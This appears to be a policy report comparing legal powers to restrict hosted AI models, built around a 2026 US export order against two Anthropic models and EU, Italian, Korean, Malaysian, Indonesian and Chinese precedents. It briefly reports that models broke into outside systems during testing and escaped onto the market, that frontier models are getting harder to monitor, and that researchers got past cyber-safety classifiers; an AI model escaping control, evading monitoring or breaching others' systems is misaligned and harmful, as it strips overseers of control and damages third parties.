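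Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick wrote a different order, which required a license for the two models and didn't mention particular answers or say which controlled items those answers would help someone make. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with cyberattacks and, as before, an answer that nobody has requested yet counts only as potential access.

To justify a ban on all foreign use, Rozenshtein explains, the government must also argue that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak to keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, and that only cutting off the model would work. The legal case therefore depends on the disputed evidence about the jailbreak. If the Amazon researchers' technique exposed little that weaker models couldn't produce, the case for a blanket ban is much weaker. If it would also have worked on much harder targets, the ban looks more reasonable,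 though it would still cover a great many harmless conversations.

Two other points favor the government. Harvard Law Review accepts that Congress appears to have ratified BIS's power to define exports to include deemed exports, which were already a legal fiction. Courts also often defer to the executive on national security. In a case about a different statute, discussed below, a federal appeals court sided with the government on ambiguous wording partly for that reason.

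The Remote Access Security Act is evidence against this. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it would let BIS control foreign remote access to technology under the EAR. Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power. But BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November.

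The order's legal basis was reasonable for the weights, arguable for dangerous answers, and weak for ordinary use by people with no link to a hostile intelligence service. A customer sued, but no court ruled on any of this before the controls ended. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on June 30 but kept the department's legal theory, again writing of exports and deemed exports of the models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him.

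### A public rule with its own control number

BIS could instead have published a rule adding certain models to the control list. The list already had an entry, 4E091, that covered the weights of some AI models, but BIS was not enforcing it. The Biden administration created the entry in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

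Accounts disagree about when the rule ended. Rozenshtein says President Trump rescinded it immediately on his return to office, while Harvard Law Review gives May 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced".

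So entry 4E091 was still formally in the EAR on June 12, but to use it, the department would have had to revive a policy it had publicly blamed for stifling American innovation. Doing so would not have solved the main legal problem, because the entry covered weights and Anthropic's customers never received any. A control number identifies the controlled item but doesn't determine whether answering a prompt exports it.

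A public rule also applies to every developer whose model meets the same test, which reduces suspicion that officials are singling out one company, and developers can read it before they release a product. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. For models with strong cyber abilities, BIS would have to publish a threshold, which officials may not want to do if the threshold reveals what they fear.

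Acting quickly doesn't always require a secret letter. Once BIS has drafted a public rule, it can put the rule into force without months of consultation. It released the November rule on November 15, put it into force four days later, and allowed 60 days for comments afterwards. Drafting the rule surely took much longer, though, and an official facing an urgent threat may not have a draft ready.

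In the November rule, which it had time to plan, BIS addressed remote access by controlling hardware. The rule now requires a license to ship or transfer advanced chips abroad if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR. Since the rule concerns chips and servers abroad, it doesn't settle whether using a model hosted in the United States is an export.

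### Powers that reach services

Export law also has a tool that depends less on an item crossing a border. ECRA requires the president to control what "U.S. persons", including American companies, do in connection with foreign military intelligence services. The resulting rule, § 744.6 of the EAR, limits the "support" that U.S. persons can give to military-intelligence uses and users. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to clarify what counts as support and to extend the rule to foreign militaries and other intelligence agencies.

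This power would have matched the fear in Lutnick's letter better than a deemed export does. Knowingly giving a Russian military-intelligence unit access to Mythos 5 looks like support, whether or not Anthropic has exported anything. The power is also narrower, because it covers support for particular users. It could justify an order to screen for those users and cut them off, but it is hard to see how it could justify cutting off a hospital in Canada.

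The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) reaches further into ordinary commerce. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can restrict many transactions with foreign countries and persons. The Treasury Department uses the Act to impose sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. The Act is a more natural basis than the EAR for cutting off a sanctioned country from a hosted model.

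The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be a worse basis for the June order. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and Anthropic could argue that a model's written answers fall into that category. Harvard Law Review also considers an existing emergency, declared in Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. But that order is aimed at technology coming into the United States, and it requires officials to say which countries or persons are adversaries. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A new emergency declaration could solve some of these problems, but it would require a public and probably contentious decision by the president.

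### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and the government can use it to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to require developers to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

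The Act is most useful when a government wants more of something or information about it. An official could use it to ask how a model performed in tests or to secure computing power for a defense agency. It is less suited to withdrawing a product from the public. The allocation power might allow the government to reserve a model for approved users, but Congress wrote it mainly to address shortages and put limits on using it to control the general civilian market. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

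### Exclusion from government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy from a developer without restricting anyone else's access. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic more than three months before the export order. Anthropic had refused a contract that would let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

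Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On August 27 a federal court in California rejected its use against Anthropic and permanently blocked that designation. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and covers what "any person" might do. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that statute by two votes to one.

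Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The court did not find that Anthropic meant any harm. The department cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. It feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, as under § 3252.

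The procedure was also flawed. In a brief to the court, Anthropic (2026) said it received the formal determination, dated March 3, only on March 19. Mondaq reports that the department failed to follow the steps the Act requires before an exclusion, but that the majority treated this as a harmless error. Some procedural mistakes therefore apparently don't prevent a government from using this power, at least before this panel.

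The panel's decision may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

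The § 4713 designation stands for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defense contractors to treat it as an active requirement, but according to Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The power can hurt a developer badly. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the power would not have addressed the fear behind the June order, because it leaves the public version of a model online and available to every foreign user. It also takes the model away from defense agencies and contractors that might want to use it to find flaws in their own systems.

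It also made the June order look worse. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic specifically, and Hegseth encouraged that speculation by celebrating the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. An official who uses one legal power to punish a developer will find it harder to persuade people that he is using the next one only for safety.

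### An informal request

Officials can also ask a company to restrict a model voluntarily, as they did before the June order. Anthropic reportedly refused, but OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 and called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under Executive Order 14409.

Officials can make a request quickly, without having to establish what counts as an export. A request can also be better targeted than an order, since a developer can offer to change one safeguard or delay one feature. These advantages matter in the first hours of a dispute, when officials know little. A developer that thinks the request is mistaken can refuse, and officials must then either produce better evidence or find a legal power.

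But once refusing a request looks risky, as it did for OpenAI in June, the government gets much of the effect of an order without having to identify a statute, state a reason or set an end date. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts closed-door pressure and emergency export controls among the government's "blunt tools". A written request with a reason and a deadline would avoid some of these problems and be almost as fast.

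### The powers compared

None of these powers was designed to withdraw a hosted model from the public. The is-informed letter came closest in June because it was fast and binding, and because Anthropic chose to obey it. For a narrower aim, such as keeping a model from Russian military intelligence, sanctions or the control on U.S. persons give the government a stronger legal basis.

| Power | What the government needs | What it reaches | Main cost or weakness |
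|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A finding of risk, and an export of an item under the EAR | One company, immediately | Doubtful authority over hosted use; no public standard |
| Public rule with a control number | A published definition of the covered models | Every developer with such a model | Takes time to draft; doesn't settle whether use is an export |
| Control on U.S. persons' support | A link to foreign military intelligence | Services as well as items | Too narrow for a worldwide ban |
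| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Transactions and some cloud services | Exempts informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need | Priority orders, allocation, information | Not designed to withdraw a product |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | A reasonable finding of supply-chain risk | Defense contracts and contractors | Leaves public and foreign access untouched |
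| Informal request | The developer's agreement | Whatever the developer accepts | No legal duty; pressure without a record or an appeal |

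## How other jurisdictions restrict a model and close the case

The European Union has a law that lets officials require a developer to withdraw an AI model, though they haven't publicly used it yet. The United States had no such law in June 2026. Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia have restricted AI services under older laws on privacy or online content, and each ended its restriction after the developer made changes. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before they open a service to the public.

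### The European Union's sequence of powers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "providers" of general-purpose AI models, mainly the companies that develop them. The duties are heavier for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of these models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control. They must also report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these duties, and Articles 90 to 93 set out what it can do when it suspects a problem.

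Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal criteria for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, and at least a simple majority of the members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). An alert restricts nothing by itself, and the Commission can act without one. But it would give officials a written, reasoned case from people with no product to sell. Officials in Washington are not publicly known to have had such a case when Amazon phoned them on June 11.

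Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is made.

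If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

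The access can go much deeper than an ordinary customer's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators can get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to the choice.

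With this much access, an independent evaluator could run the test on harder code that was missing from the public evidence about Fable 5.

Article 93 contains the restrictions themselves. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with certain of its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
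- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Although these measures are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Oddly, the European Commission's *Article 93*, as worded, requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a safeguard but not before it can request a recall. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would presumably stop officials from using the harsher power on weaker evidence, but the article doesn't make this clear.

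Under the same article, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue with the Commission. The Commission can then make the commitments binding in a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

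This route to closing a case is set out in the law, but it only partly covers how a restriction ends. The dialogue takes place before the Commission requests a measure, so the commitments mostly serve to avoid a withdrawal. Article 93 contains no procedure for returning a withdrawn model to the market. It sets no review date and no test that the developer must pass. The Commission could presumably accept a repair and cancel its request, but it would have to devise the terms itself.

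### Urgent measures and the right to be heard

The European Commission can also act before it has finished investigating. Under the implementing regulation, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears on first examination to show an infringement of the Act.

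The Commission's power to impose interim measures is the EU power closest to the June 12 order. The main difference is that the Commission would have to identify a breach of a legal duty, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk, and a jailbreak doesn't necessarily prove one. But the regulation meant to carry out the Act sets no time limit on interim measures. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because the Commission created it in that regulation and Article 93 of the Act doesn't mention it.

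A provider's procedural rights come partly from an older product safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that extends these rights to providers of AI models. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), officials must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they impose a measure, state the exact grounds for it, and tell the company what remedies it has. If the matter is too urgent to hear the company first, they can act immediately, but must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

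Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the documents behind the findings with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see unredacted versions under confidentiality terms. This arrangement would suit a dispute over a jailbreak, because publishing the evidence could help attackers, but the developer cannot answer the claim without seeing it. In June, by contrast, officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details.

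### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The Commission sent its first information requests later that month, probably on August 24, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which may explain the later date.

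One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered the missing summaries and copyright.

The requests were binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested". Simple requests are voluntary in some other parts of EU law, and Mondaq notes that they are also voluntary for certain AI systems under a different article of the Act. Virkkunen told reporters that all the companies that received the security questions had answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

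At a press briefing on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

In October, lawyers began to question whether the Act covered those incidents, because the models were still being tested at the time. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the reply, suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission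 and the companies. If the Act doesn't apply to a model until it is on the market, the Commission may also have trouble demanding changes before future launches, even though its interim measures seem designed partly to prevent launches.

On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, whether they had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that the AI Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned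 of some incidents from the press, although companies must report them.

Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and investigations as a possible later one, although Punto Informatico called the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. By late November the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a restriction under Article 93 or any binding commitments. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarizes, urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The EU's procedure is better documented than the American one, but until the Commission follows up, it is untested and nobody knows how quickly the Commission could complete it in an emergency.

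### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's restriction on ChatGPT is the oldest and best-documented case of a restriction being imposed and then lifted. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

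The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The breach had drawn its attention, but it also found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate information about real people, and didn't check whether users were children. None of these objections concerned dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it began blocking users there on March 31.

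On April 11 the Garante issued a second order, which listed what OpenAI had to do to get the ban suspended. By April 30 it had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
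- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- ask users to confirm their age when the service returned.

Other tasks had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by May 15, submit a plan for proper age verification by May 31, and have the system in place by September 30. The service could therefore return once OpenAI had fixed the most pressing problems, while the Garante still required the remaining measures. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, four weeks after blocking it and two days before the April 30 deadline.

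The Garante kept investigating after the service returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, having found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, breached its duty of transparency and failed to report the 2023 data breach to the authority. It also ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The legal dispute had by then lasted three years, although the service had returned after a month. The ruling concerned the fine and doesn't establish that the original suspension was unlawful, but it shows that a court may not test a regulator's view of the law until years after a restriction is lifted.

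### South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app quickly became one of the most downloaded in the world. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to the company on January 31 to ask how it collected and stored Koreans' data. In mid-February, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law when it launched in South Korea. The PIPC recommended suspending the app while DeepSeek made improvements, and the company agreed. New downloads stopped on the evening of February 15.

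This measure was more a request than an order, and it was narrow. People who already had the app could keep using it, though the PIPC told them not to enter personal information, and the website stayed open. The measure therefore only limited the number of new users during the investigation. It did not cover R1's weights, which anyone could already download and run without sending data to DeepSeek.

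On April 24 the PIPC published its findings under the Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting their consent or disclosing the transfers. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano on April 10. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish a privacy policy in Korean.

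Downloads resumed on April 28, after about ten weeks. Under Korean law, this kind of recommendation becomes a binding corrective order once a company accepts it, and the company must then report what it has done. The PIPC could therefore let the app return before every correction was complete, much as Italy had with ChatGPT. The PIPC did not announce a fine with its findings.

In Italy, DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate there and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante responded on January 30, 2025, by ordering the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek was willing to negotiate with the Korean regulator, which had similar concerns, but not with the Garante.

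### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network, where Grok answers requests in public. On January 9 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but subscribers still could.

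On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to make sure they don't carry or help spread prohibited content. The ministry summoned X to explain itself.

Malaysia followed on January 11. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) had sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8 demanding effective safeguards. It judged their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse after it happened. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act already made it an offense to transmit obscene content. The MCMC said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place.

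On January 14, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after 12 days, once the MCMC was satisfied that X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after 22 days. X had sent the ministry a letter listing its measures, and the ministry said the restoration was conditional. It would keep testing the service and block it again if it found further violations.

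The governments imposed these blocks quickly, partly because they could have internet providers block the service without xAI's help. For the same reason, users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides their location. The fix was fairly easy to check because an official can ask Grok for a forbidden image and see whether it produces one, whereas testing a cyber safeguard takes specialists and many attempts.

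Help Net Security reports that the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while Grok stayed available. The EU later amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content, effective December 2, 2026.

### China's assessment and filing rule

China has a standing approval rule, so officials can hold a service back without first finding a fault. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require developers to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their public service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt.

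China formally calls the process "filing", but officials test the service and can refuse to register it, which makes the process close to a license. Its cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document published in February 2024. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The last requirement is worth borrowing, because it stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

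Much of the test is political, however. The prohibited content includes material that officials consider subversive or harmful to national unity, as well as discrimination and violations of privacy. A developer that fails can change its model and apply again through the same process.

### Reasons, conditions and appeals compared

| Procedure | Published reasons | Published conditions | Right of appeal |
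|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Officials must give exact grounds to the provider, not necessarily to the public | Commitments can become binding; no stated test for a model's return | EU courts |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Full order citing the articles of the GDPR | Itemized list with deadlines | Italian courts |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Brief at first; detailed findings in April | List of corrections, four days before downloads resumed | Korean courts, against a formal order |
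| Malaysia, Grok | Statement with the dates of its notices and the fault in the replies | General demand for effective safeguards | Appeal tribunal, then judicial review |
| Indonesia, Grok | Short statement citing a regulation | General demand for compliance | Administrative courts |
| China's filing rule | Public rules, but no routine publication of reasons for refusals | Detailed test thresholds | General administrative remedies |

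Italy did best on the first two points. A reader of the Garante's orders could see which duties OpenAI had allegedly broken and later check whether it had done what the authority asked. Nobody outside the negotiations could check X's repairs as closely, because "effective safeguards" doesn't specify a failure rate or a testing method. A cyber regulator has some reason to be less open than Italy, since a detailed description of a jailbreak is useful to attackers. But it could still publish the standard a repair must meet and keep the technique secret.

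The right of appeal did little to shorten any of these restrictions. As a foreign company, OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the Garante's first order in court, but it negotiated and had ChatGPT running again in less than half that time. DeepSeek and X also negotiated instead of waiting for a judge. A company that is losing customers every day will usually accept conditions it might have defeated in court a year later, which gives the regulator considerable power to ask for more than the law requires.

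A published list of conditions lets outsiders see what the regulator is asking for and makes it harder for the regulator to add demands later. OpenAI received its list 12 days after the ban and resumed service 17 days after that. If Anthropic's letter of June 12 contained such a list, it has not become public.

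## Setting the scope of an order and complying with it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 restricted only foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Americans lost access to both models too, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

Officials may have expected this. They had already asked Anthropic to take both models down, and export law gives them no power over an American who uses a model in the United States. An order against every foreign person was probably the closest the department could come to ordering a full withdrawal.

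### What the letter required

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The company needed a license "until further notice" to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

That wording restricted both people and places. The "foreign persons" included Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as Harvard Law Review explains, any organization incorporated outside the United States, but not lawful residents. If using a hosted model is an export, as the department claimed, the restriction on destinations also covered an American citizen who logged in from Paris. Anthropic therefore had to know each user's location as well as whether the user was a foreign person.

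The license requirement and the threat of penalties in the government's letter applied immediately. News reports often attach a 90-minute deadline to the order, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. But the company source who described the deadline to Axios said that officials set it in a phone call at 1 p.m., so it had run out almost three hours before the letter arrived.

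By 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after Anthropic received the letter, AWS had posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

A user opens an account by giving an email address and filling in a form, and the developer sees the internet address the user connects from. None of this shows nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that a commercial virtual private network easily disguises a user's location. Even an accurate location wouldn't have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American at the next desk. The order also didn't stop the American from forwarding the model's answers to the French engineer.

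Checking identity documents would have solved part of the problem. Within days of the order, Anthropic announced a privacy policy that, from July 8, lets it ask some users for government identification and biometric data. Gizmodo reported speculation that the company could use such checks to restore access to the models for users who prove they are US citizens. Anthropic said only that the checks help keep its services safe and secure. According to Techzine (2026), the policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions.

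Business accounts are harder to check because a company may connect thousands of employees or customers to the model through one account, and Anthropic sees the company's software, not the person typing. Only the company could check each person's status, and Anthropic would have had to trust the company's answer while facing the penalties itself.

For Fable 5, a complete shutdown was almost the only safe way to comply that evening. The case for shutting down Mythos 5 is less clear, because it went only to vetted Glasswing partners. Anthropic knew which organizations had access, but not the nationality of everyone who used the model there. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that security companies depend on non-citizens in engineering and research. To keep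 Mythos 5 running even for American partners, Anthropic would have needed each of them to separate its staff by citizenship overnight.

### Six ways to draw an order

Officials can limit an order by nationality, country, customer, use, model version or custody of the weights. They can also combine these limits, as Lutnick did when he restricted two named models by nationality and destination.

| Limit | What it protects against | What the developer must verify | How it fails |
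|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Use by foreigners, including those inside the country | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Most accounts don't record it, and a citizen can pass on the answers |
| Country | Use from hostile states | Where users are and who controls their accounts | Users disguise their location or work through a company elsewhere |
| Named customer | Use by anyone not on an approved list, or by anyone on a banned list | That the account really belongs to the named organization | An approved list leaves out useful defenders; a banned customer opens a new account |
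| Type of use | Dangerous tasks, such as writing exploits | What each request is for | Attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and jailbreaks get past the filters |
| Model version | The abilities of one release | Which model answers each request | A successor or a competitor's model offers the same abilities |
| Custody of the weights | Theft or transfer of the model itself | Who can copy the weights, and where the servers are | Hosted users can still misuse the model |

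A limit by country would have matched the fear about military intelligence in Lutnick's letter more closely than a limit by nationality. A country limit would mostly stop honest users, since an intelligence service can hide its location. But a service that can hide its location can probably also obtain an American's account, so extending the ban to every foreigner adds a lot of disruption for little protection.

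On June 26, the department removed the license requirement for a list of named customers. Its second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), covered the listed organizations "and their foreign national employees", so those organizations did not have to separate their staff by nationality.

Limiting an order by type of use is attractive for a general-purpose product. Mayer Brown suggests that the June 12 letter can be read narrowly, as aimed at the models' offensive outputs rather than at AI models in general. An order written that way would have left Fable 5 available for most work. But Anthropic enforces such limits with its classifiers, and researchers had just got past them. Officials could still have asked Anthropic to send a much wider range of coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days. That would have annoyed many programmers,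 but it would have disrupted their work less than losing the model.

An order covering a model's weights could have effects that the developer's customers never see. AWS offered Fable 5 from two of its regions at launch, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to Channy (2026). If AWS ran the model in Stockholm rather than only accepting requests there, the weights had already left the United States. Such an order also affects the developer's own researchers. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but he didn't mention Fable 5. The two models share the same weights, so for four days foreign employees could apparently work on those weights as Mythos 5 but not as Fable 5.

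That oddity suggests nobody had thought much about how the limits would work inside the company. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the export controls and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Officials could still have learned which limits Anthropic could enforce from a short call to CAISI's technical staff.

### Carrying out an order

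A developer controls the servers, so it can usually cut off a model quickly, but finding every route to the model is harder. The developer should block the model in its apps, API and internal tools, then ask each reseller to do the same. It should ask officials in writing about any unclear wording in the order and record when it closed each route. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic had to mention the June 12 letter in the "Additional Information" field of any license application.

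A cloud reseller has to block the model in every region. The sample code in AWS's launch post uses the identifier "global.anthropic.claude-fable-5" for Fable 5. The word "global" marks a routing profile that can send a request to more than one region, so if the model were blocked only in Virginia, requests might still reach it in another region.

The reseller also has to decide how to handle requests that are still arriving. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and that new requests quietly went to another model. Automatic substitution keeps customers' software working, but customers may not notice that a different model is checking their code. A reseller should name the substitute in each answer, or return a clear error if the customer hasn't agreed to a substitute.

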